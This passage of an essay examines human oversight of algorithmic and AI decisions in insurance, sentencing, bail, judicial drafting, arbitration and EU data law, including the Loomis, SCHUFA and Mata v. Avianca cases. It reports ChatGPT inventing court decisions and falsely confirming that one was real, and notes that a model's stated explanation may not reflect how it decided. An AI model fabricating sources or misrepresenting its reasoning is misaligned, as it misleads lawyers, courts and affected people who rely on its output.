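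Reversals on appeal show that some refusals were wrong, but they don't show how many. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of these refusals, and more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. Insurers therefore reversed roughly one in ten of all refusals, but most refusals were never appealed. Some reversals probably also reflect documents that the first reviewer didn't have.

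A regulator could get a better estimate by sending a random sample of refusals to independent doctors, whether or not the patients had appealed. The doctors would need to see the information available at the time and anything else the insurer should have requested. Random sampling would matter most for small claims like those on Cigna's list, where the company expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. SB 1120 requires insurers to review how their software performs, but it doesn't require them to test how carefully doctors check it.

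## Sentencing scores, draft rulings and an AI arbitrator

Courts now use risk scores to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend and chatbots to draft rulings, and an AI arbitrator can propose who should win a dispute. A person still formally decides each case, but a judge's signature, like that of an insurer's medical director, doesn't prove that the signer examined it.

### Eric Loomis's risk score

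Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. As the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) explains, COMPAS gives three scores from one to ten, for the risk before trial, the risk of reoffending in general and the risk of violence. Loomis scored high on all three.

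The judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that the use of the score had denied him a fair process.

Loomis's main complaint was that Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treats it as a trade secret and doesn't disclose how it weighs the information. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as the one recording 12 arrests, and could argue that the scores were wrong. This only partly answers the complaint, because a defendant who agrees that he has 12 arrests still can't dispute how much they should count.

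Loomis also argued that he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case, while COMPAS compares people with groups. The court accepted that the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals, but thought a judge could still use them alongside other information. It rejected his objection to the program's use of gender because men reoffend more often than women, and a score that ignored this would be less accurate for both.

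The court therefore allowed judges to consider COMPAS when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision, and what the conditions of supervision should be. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must list these limits and carry five warnings:

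- The developer has kept secret how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals.
- Some studies question whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- It compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
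- Its developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The permitted and forbidden uses overlap. A judge who decides that an offender can't be supervised safely in the community has more or less decided to imprison him. The court tried to handle this by adding that a score must never be the "determinative" factor in the decision about supervision. But a score is useful only if it can change the result, in which case it will sometimes determine the outcome of a close case.

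The court avoided this problem because the trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That is hard to verify, and the judge may not have known how three high scores affected his reading of the rest of the file. The warnings may not help much, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted trial judges who consider such tools to set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record, which would at least give an appeal court something to examine.

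### Why a score can be fair and unfair at once

One of the studies behind the warning about minority offenders was ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. It found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk. Northpointe replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups, which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

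| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| High score, and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| High score, but don't reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Share of high scorers who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of those who don't reoffend who had a high score | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, 60 per cent of high scorers reoffend, so a high score means the same thing. But someone in group A who would not have reoffended is more than twice as likely to receive a high score as such a person in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that if groups reoffend at different rates and an imperfect score is equally reliable for both, its error rates can't all match. Recorded reoffending rates also depend on whom the police arrest.

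Even with better data, somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. In Loomis's case, the designers of a secret program had made that choice before the judge saw the file.

### What an algorithm might do for bail

The decision whether to jail someone awaiting trial is a better candidate for an algorithm. In New York City, the legal question was mainly whether the defendant would return to court, which is a prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on several years of the city's cases and simulated the results of letting it decide whom to release. Their main estimate was that it could cut "crime" by up to about 25 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to about 42 per cent fewer with no increase in crime.

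"Crime" here mostly means failure to appear in court, which is what the model predicted, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the study. About 15 per cent of released defendants failed to appear, so cutting that by a quarter would leave about 11 per cent. The other option would be a larger change, with the algorithm jailing about 15 of every 100 defendants where judges jailed about 26.

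Nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges jailed would have returned to court if released. The main simulation behind these estimates assumes that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, a judge releases 80, and 16 of those miss court. The algorithm would predict that 4 of the other 20 would have missed court. But if the judge jailed those 20 because they had talked about leaving the state, perhaps 10 of them would have missed it.

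Kleinberg and colleagues tested this using the city's more or less random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom were much more lenient than others. Starting with the people lenient judges had released, the researchers hypothetically jailed those with the highest predicted risk until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, then compared the results with that judge's. The outcomes were all known because these people had actually been released. The algorithm did better, which suggests that judges' mistakes outweighed the benefit of their private information.

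The simulation also lets the algorithm decide, which the tool position would not allow. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining tenth did better than the algorithm. Most of these judges therefore failed the same review condition that applies in medicine. Courts could let only the best judges override the algorithm, but they would find it awkward to tell nine judges in ten that they had lost that power.

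Judges may also have reasons to be too harsh. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides How Algorithms and Humans Interact in Judges' Decisions About Bail* points out that a mistaken release becomes visible when the defendant misses court, while nobody can observe a mistaken detention. An algorithm that recommends release may help by protecting the judge from some of the blame if the defendant misses court. That would improve decisions by making judges less accountable for them, which conflicts with the assumption that more accountability always produces better judgement.

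The bail study doesn't support using risk scores to set sentences. As the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted, sentencing also serves purposes such as retribution and deterrence, and the risk of reoffending is irrelevant to what someone deserves for a past crime. A judge with a perfect prediction of reoffending still might not know whether a burglary deserves one year or three.

### Two federal orders that judges withdrew

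On 20 July 2025, a federal court in Mississippi published an order temporarily blocking a state law that restricted diversity programmes in public education. The judge replaced the order three days later, after the defendants pointed out errors. Wingate (2025), the judge in the case, later explained in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a drafting assistant, and that the court had published an early draft that had not gone through the usual checks.

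Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion the same summer. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, and the opinion quoted cases that didn't exist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reported that the two judges' orders, between them, misquoted state law, named people who had nothing to do with the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Litigants found the errors in both cases, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

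Wingate wrote that the mistakes did not affect his core legal reasoning or his judgment on the merits. If so, a person decided the case and the machine only wrote up the explanation. But writing an opinion also tests the decision, because judges sometimes change their minds when they can't justify the result they first intended. A chatbot can produce a fluent justification for either side, so a judge who leaves the drafting to one may lose that check.

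Wingate blamed a "lapse in human oversight" and took unspecified action over the clerk's conduct, but accepted that checking the cases cited in his orders was his own job. He now has a second clerk review every draft and attaches printed copies of the cases cited. Neals has banned his staff from using AI to draft opinions. Other judges allow AI drafting. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* describes one, named Goddard, who uses AI for initial drafts of orders under rules she wrote for her own staff.

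### What judges may leave to AI

Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that users verify everything AI produces and reminds them they are accountable for it, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). The courts declined to publish the guidance, so litigants can't easily tell whether a judge has followed it.

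The judiciary of England and Wales first issued its guidance on AI in December 2023 and last updated it, as far as is known, in October 2025. Under it, judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. They may find AI useful for summarising long documents, but the guidance advises against using it for legal analysis or for research they can't verify independently. Judges who follow the guidance generally don't have to disclose that they used AI.

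China's Supreme People's Court was more categorical in a December 2022 opinion. It encouraged courts to use AI to find similar cases and help draft documents, partly to make rulings more consistent. But it said that AI must never replace a judge in deciding a case, however far the technology advances, and that judges remain responsible for their decisions. That makes judging a non-delegable decision in the full sense. By contrast, the English advice against using chatbots for legal analysis is based on their poor performance, so it could change as they improve.

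Software can have a lot of influence on rulings even when a strict rule leaves the decision to the judge. Some Chinese courts have used systems that flag draft judgments that depart from those in similar cases. Judges are free to ignore the flag, but those who have to explain every departure to a superior may find it easier to follow the software.

### What a lawyer's signature promises

The best-known case of AI use in court papers is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee. His lawyer Steven Schwartz researched the case with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. When Schwartz asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT replied that it was. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had not read the cases it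 cited.

Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions. He found nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. The lawyers made matters much worse by defending the cases even after the court and the other side had failed to find them.

LoDuca hadn't used ChatGPT, but he was responsible for the filing because he had signed it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, he believes its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court described this as a personal duty that the signer can't leave to a partner or a trusted subordinate. By signing, the lawyer represents that he has applied his own judgement to the document, and his duty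 is the same whether a subordinate or a chatbot wrote the first draft.

This rule goes further than the non-delegable duty in the English swimming case, where the authority could delegate the task as long as it remained responsible for the result. A lawyer who files a document without reading it breaks the rule even if they pay for the harm it causes. The rule is therefore one of the few that already legally require a person to form their own judgement, as supporters of the tool position want.

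Fines have not stopped lawyers from filing invented citations, and judges in many countries have since dealt with them. As of October 2025, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts did not systematically track such cases nationally. Courts have responded with heavier penalties. In July 2025, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Anna Manasco of Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar. One had added ChatGPT's citations, and the other two had let the filings go out under their names unchecked. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were invented.

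Masley's doubts about whether punishment improves behaviour seem reasonable here. Even so, the rule makes it clear who is responsible, and a lawyer can confirm in a minute that a cited case exists. It is harder to check whether the case supports the argument, or whether the chatbot has left out another case that would defeat it.

Judges sign their rulings too, but nobody fined Wingate or Neals. It makes sense to protect judges from penalties for their decisions, since they might otherwise decide cases to please whoever can punish them. But with that protection, a judge who publishes an invented case only has to write a letter, even though a lawyer would risk their career by filing one.

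### How the AI arbitrator works

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private arbitrator decide it instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes based only on documents. The AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) reports that the association trained the system on past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. The AAA has since opened the service to commercial disputes.

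The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its product page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, describe roughly this process:

1. The claimant files the claim online and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process, and otherwise the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. Both sides submit arguments and documents, and neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything else.
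3. The AI summarises the claims, evidence and law, and the parties correct or comment on the summaries.
4. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's list. The parties can object to the choice, for example on grounds of bias.
5. The AI identifies and analyses the key issues, and the arbitrator edits or comments on its work.
6. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing it.

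The American Arbitration Association insists that its AI doesn't decide cases, but under its rules the parties consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision". The original *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) gave the human arbitrator the role of reviewing, validating and finalising that decision. The February 2026 version added "revising as needed". This mainly changed the emphasis, since the arbitrator could already rewrite any part of the draft, but the original wording made the human sound like someone checking another arbitrator's work.

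Formally, then, the human arbitrator has full authority to change the result. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* observes that the safeguard depends on how actively arbitrators scrutinise each case. It helps that they comment on the AI's analysis before it drafts the award, rather than just receiving a finished answer. But they see the AI's analysis of the issues early, and the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The parties can't judge how much the arbitrator contributed, because they never see the AI's analysis or its draft.

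The American Arbitration Association promises in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that accountability "stays human", but in practice there is little of it. The rules protect the association and the arbitrator from liability for anything they do in the case, and neither can be called to testify about it. After the award, the arbitrator may correct only clerical and calculation errors. US courts can set aside an award on grounds such as fraud or bias, but ordinarily not because the arbitrator got the law or the facts wrong. Most of these limits also apply to ordinary arbitration. Because of them, the arbitrator's review of the draft is usually the last chance to correct a serious mistake.

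### Results so far

The association claims that cases finish 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less. It now calls these figures "early results", but it published the same ones in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing". They may be right, but they are not evidence of how real cases have gone. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports a more optimistic projection by the association, that an award will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would cut the time by 40 to 50 per cent.

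Even the smaller saving may depend on how quickly the parties act. If both sides use all the time the rules allow, agreeing to the process, exchanging three rounds of submissions and waiting for the award take 45 business days, not counting the time for comments on the summaries. Forty of those days are for the parties' decisions and writing, which a faster arbitrator doesn't shorten.

As of December 2026, the association's product page did not give the number of cases decided or how often arbitrators changed the AI's proposed outcome. The second figure would be more useful than the time saved. The association could also test its arbitrators, as an insurer could test its doctors, by planting errors in proposed outcomes for past disputes where it already has the real awards.

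### The case for a machine judge

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that we should judge a ruling by its quality, not by whether a person wrote it. He proposes a competition in which a program and human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts assesses them without knowing which are which. If the panel finds the program's opinions at least as persuasive as a typical judge's, Volokh would accept the program as a judge. He doesn't think it matters whether the program understands law as people do. A human judge gives us a decision and the reasons for it, and we don't inspect her mental processes either.

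Volokh's view has the merit of requiring critics to identify a fault in the ruling itself. If they can't, they seem to be objecting to the machine that wrote it. A cheap and fast machine judge would also help people who currently can't afford to go to court or can't wait two years for a result.

But persuasiveness is a risky test, because an AI can write persuasively even when it is wrong. Schwartz found ChatGPT's invented cases convincing enough to file. The panel would need to check the record and the law behind each opinion, and might still miss errors that only show up across many cases. A judge who is slightly too hard on tenants affects only those in one courtroom, but a program used everywhere would affect all tenants, and an appeal to another copy of it wouldn't help because the copy would have the same bias.

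For *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-4o an appeal in an invented war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The materials varied in whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic, though sympathy should have been legally irrelevant. The human judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to behave more like the judges, but failed.

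A follow-up study by the same researchers tested a more recent model, GPT-5, on a dispute over which state's law applied to a car accident. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so about half the time.

These results will impress someone who thinks judges should apply the law as written, but they don't show that the model would be a good judge in real cases. Each experiment used one invented dispute with the facts already set out, and most of the difficulty in a trial is establishing the facts. It also isn't clear that the human judges were simply mistaken. They may have been influenced by a likeable defendant, which is unfair to dislikeable ones, or they may have felt that applying the rule strictly would be unjust.

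### Reasons, mercy and the authority to punish

Courts give reasons in public so that the parties can challenge them and other people can see what the law requires. A machine can write reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced its decision. If a model refuses a claim because of some pattern in the claimant's name and then writes about the contract, the opinion hides the real reason. Human judges rationalise too, and they probably didn't list sympathy for the war crimes defendant among their reasons. So this objection needs evidence that machines rationalise more than judges do, or that they are harder to catch. In one respect they may be easier to catch, because researchers can run the same case a thousand times with only the name changed.

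Mercy is harder to fit into Volokh's test. A judge who shows mercy gives an offender less punishment than the rules would justify, perhaps because the offender is dying or is the only carer for a disabled child. A program could take such facts into account, and might do so more consistently than judges do. On one view, though, mercy is valuable because someone with the right to punish chooses not to, and a program that deducts two years for a terminal illness is only applying a more detailed rule. The difference would matter little to a prisoner who is released, but it may matter more to the public, who could reasonably want a person to weigh each exception and be accountable for it.

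The most serious objection is that no test of accuracy could give a machine the authority to punish, because that authority comes from an office that the public has created and can control. Suppose a retired judge with perfect judgement kidnaps burglars and keeps them in her cellar for exactly the term they deserve. She has no right to do this, even though her sentences are as accurate as a court's could be.

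A legislature could still create the office of machine judge, just as legislatures already fix some penalties in advance and let cameras detect speeding. The objection to machine judges has to be that criminal punishment also expresses the community's condemnation, and that a person has to express it. This is close to Susienka's argument that a defendant is owed a judge who bears the moral weight of the sentence. The objection is plausible for a ten-year prison term but weak for a parking fine, which suggests that whether a machine may decide should depend on how serious the penalty is. The EU's AI Act is broader, treating AI that assists courts as high-risk.

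### How far consent goes

Arbitration almost completely avoids the problem of authority. An arbitrator has power over two building firms because they agreed to give it to her. They could have chosen an engineer with no legal training, or tossed a coin, and nobody would question their right to settle the dispute that way. If they would rather have a quick answer from a machine than pay for a longer process, it is hard to see who has grounds to object.

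Criminal courts can't rely on consent in this way, because a defendant doesn't agree to be prosecuted and can't take his case elsewhere. He can waive some rights, including the right to a jury, and most convictions in the United States follow a guilty plea. A state might therefore let defendants choose to be sentenced by an AI. But defendants often accept a plea deal because the alternative is much worse, and someone waiting in jail would feel similar pressure if an AI could sentence him months before a judge could. Victims and the public also have an interest in the sentence, and they wouldn't have agreed to let an AI decide it.

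The two settings differ in more than consent. Construction disputes are usually about money, and the firms can absorb or insure against a wrong award and often have lawyers. If two parents agreed to let an AI system decide which of them their child should live with, most people would still hesitate, because the child hasn't agreed and a mistake could shape her life. So consent is a reason to let a machine decide between willing parties, but it doesn't make every dispute suitable.

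Parties also have to know what they are accepting. Firms that use the AI arbitrator agree that a person will review its decision and may revise it. If that person only skims the draft, the firms don't get the review they agreed to, much as the insurance customers didn't get the doctor's decision their plans promised.

Consent is weakest when it is given in a contract that the other side wrote. Many American companies require customers and employees to agree to arbitration before any dispute arises, often in terms that few people read. Under the association's current rules, someone who receives a claim can turn down the AI arbitrator and have an ordinary arbitration. A phone company that wanted AI to decide its customers' complaints would have a reason to get them to sign away that choice in advance.

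## The SCHUFA ruling and the European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that no human has made. A phone company, for example, can't simply leave important decisions about its customers to software. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China and the United States among those that have endorsed similar rights. But it can be hard to tell whether a machine made a decision when an employee has signed it.

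### A prohibition with exceptions

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person if it is "based solely on automated processing" and has a legal effect on that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things like someone's health, performance at work or ability to pay.

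Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it works as a prohibition. A company can therefore break it even if nobody objects. There are three exceptions:

- The automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

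Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

Where an exception to Article 22 applies, a machine can have the final say. A human reviews the decision only if the affected person asks, usually after it has taken effect. "A right to a human decision" therefore overstates what the article guarantees.

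### Who refused the loan?

The woman known as OQ in the court papers was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions about contracts.

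A bank in this position can reply that it merely followed the score. It also can't explain the score, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The agency could explain the bank's refusal, but it denied making the decision.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

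The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect on OQ, the loan applicant, was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people in OQ's position would be unable to get an explanation.

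Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish predictions from decisions. A credit score is a prediction, but the CJEU treated it as a decision because of how banks used it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this part of the ruling rests on a factual finding about banks' behaviour, so a score that banks used differently might not count as a decision.

The ruling still allowed credit scoring, but SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions. The case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one, as Michalsons explains. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

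### A bank where someone signs every case

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a month. An outside agency scores each applicant, and a loan officer opens every file, reads the score and signs the decision. Two hundred applicants score below the recommended minimum, and the officer refuses 196 of them. The bank tells customers that a person decides every case.

Her signature probably wouldn't prevent the score from counting as an automated decision. Software calculated it without human help, and a low score led to refusal 98 per cent of the time. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling this way, arguing that human involvement made no difference because people nearly always followed the score. The CJEU did not consider a case with a signing officer, but its reasoning seems to apply to one.

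At a second bank, the officer asks low scorers for payslips and lends to 60 of the 200, so a low score leads to refusal 70 per cent of the time. It is unclear whether this bank "draws strongly" on the score, and Mondaq also questions what the phrase means in practice. Guidelines from European data protection regulators favour the second bank, because their test is whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers other factors.

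If both banks use the same agency, the woman's score could be a decision at the first bank and only advice at the second. The agency may not know how either bank uses the score. It would have to ask its clients how closely they follow its scores or, to be safe, treat every score as a decision.

The share of low scorers who are refused, like an insurer's override rate, isn't enough to establish whether the officer examined the files. This matters more if the aim is to find out whether a person exercised any judgement than if it is to let applicants get an explanation from the company that has it.

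The American judge in the Cigna case also did not accept a doctor's signature as enough, but he relied on a promise in the insurance plan and a California statute, whereas Article 22 does not depend on a promise by the company.

### What counts as an explanation

In a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month, the CJEU had to decide how much a credit agency must explain about its automated assessments. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that she was puzzled because her credit score was good. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court enforcing that finding asked the CJEU what the company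 had to tell her.

According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could tell her how different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The company must also explain any difference between its actual assessment and the result it gave her, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*.

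For example, a company could tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she has lived there for ten, she knows which error to correct. The explanation would help less if the result depended on dozens of small factors, or on one she couldn't change.

A company that uses generative AI could find it difficult to meet the requirement to describe what it "actually applied", because the explanation a language model generates may not reflect how it reached its decision. The CJEU hasn't ruled on such a system, but passing on the model's explanation would probably not be enough unless the company could show that it was true.

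A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't automatically deny access because a trade secret is at stake. Eric Loomis had less protection in Wisconsin, where the court let the developer of COMPAS keep its weights secret.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how companies design "high-risk" AI systems and how organisations use them. Under Article 14, a person overseeing such a system must be able to:

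- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The developer has to build the system so that people can oversee it. The organisation using it must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting.

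The Act lists the uses that generally count as high-risk, including these:

| Field | High-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Justice | Helping judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case; similar uses in alternative dispute resolution |
| Education | Deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education suits them, and detecting cheating in tests |
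| Essential services | Judging eligibility for public benefits and services, scoring people's credit, assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, and prioritising emergency calls or patients |

A system that only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk rules, unless it profiles people. The Act's credit category also excludes software that detects financial fraud.

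Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, a university could let software decide admissions and still comply with Article 14, as long as a competent person could override it, though Article 22 of the GDPR might still prohibit this. The AI Act's preamble says that final decisions in court must remain "a human-driven activity", but a preamble is not binding on its own.

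The AI Act also lets people ask for an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system has a legal or similarly significant effect that they consider harmful. This right can apply even when a person actually made the decision, a case that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws from 2 August 2028. Until then, people have to rely more on Article 22 for protection.

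### The attempt to loosen Article 22

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Companies can already use automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, but "necessary" is open to dispute if an employee could have made the same decision. Under the proposal, a decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it.

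Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that automation could then become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. For example, a lender that advertises loans in 60 seconds could argue that it must decide by machine because no employee works that fast. Her objection is reasonable, since the lender chose the 60-second deadline. But the change would also make the law clearer for companies that automate small, routine contracts, and customers could still ask for a human afterwards.

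The governments of the EU's member states, which negotiate together in the Council, seemed unconvinced by the Commission's change. Their first draft position, written by the Cypriot presidency in 2026, removed it, according to the German article *Datenschutz-Reform*. The Council agreed its official position in October. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22, which is consistent with the Council having dropped the amendment but doesn't prove it. Talks with the European Parliament can't start until its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. In the meantime, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

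The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions by machine if they tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest a decision and have a human intervene. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

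British law therefore allows what EU law prohibits by default. For an ordinary loan, the difference may be small, because an EU lender can often argue that an automated decision is necessary for the contract, and the safeguards are similar. The difference is larger when there is no contract or consent, such as when a council decides who gets a place in a shelter. An EU council would need a law authorising it to use software for that decision, while a UK council could do so without one if it met the Act's conditions.

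### Can people do what these laws expect?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by the American researcher Ben Green, examines 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Green argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they can't. Trials in which doctors followed errors planted in an AI's output support his view. Article 14's requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias seems particularly optimistic, since knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it.

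Green also argues that these policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. If the law requires a human overseer, an agency can buy a doubtful algorithm and tell the public that someone is checking it. In *Loomis*, the court allowed a doubtful tool, COMPAS, partly because judges were free to disagree with it. When an algorithm causes harm, the overseer can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

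Green's criticism applies especially strongly to rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions, because an agency may be able to avoid them by adding a person who does very little. The SCHUFA ruling, which came after his article, partly closes this loophole by taking into account how much the result depends on the score. His criticism still applies when a reviewer overrules the machine fairly often but does so badly.

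Green would have institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. This puts the burden on those who choose the system, who have more time and information than an overseer with a queue of cases. But an agency can't test in advance for every mistake, so people would still need a way to challenge the ones it misses.

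### Appeals instead of approvals

The best reply to Green is that a right to appeal to a human can be valuable even if people aren't good at checking every output. Someone who has received a bad decision often knows something that was missing from the machine's data and that its overseer didn't know, and an appeal gives her a chance to explain it.

An appeal can work where routine approval fails. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 50 of them. A reviewer corrects 40 per cent of wrong refusals and mistakenly overturns 5 per cent of correct ones. If she reviews all 1,000, she corrects 20 mistakes and makes about 48 new ones. If she reviews only the 60 people who appeal, 30 of whom were wrongly refused, she corrects 12 mistakes and makes one or two. Her judgement is no better, but half the refusals she reviews are wrong, rather than one in 20. She might do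 better still because applicants can bring new evidence.

However, the other 20 people who were wrongly refused get no help. They may not know they can appeal, or may lack the time or confidence. Most refusals by American Medicare Advantage insurers also go unchallenged. Appeals are therefore a poor substitute for testing the system itself, and Green's objection still applies to everyone who doesn't appeal.

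An appeal also needs a reviewer who is willing to change the result. Tech Policy Press's *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that Article 22 gives no guidance on judging the quality of a human review after the decision. A clerk who looks at the same low score and confirms the refusal has formally intervened. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling helps because a customer who knows which data counted against her can make a specific argument, which the clerk then has to answer.

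### Huq's doubts

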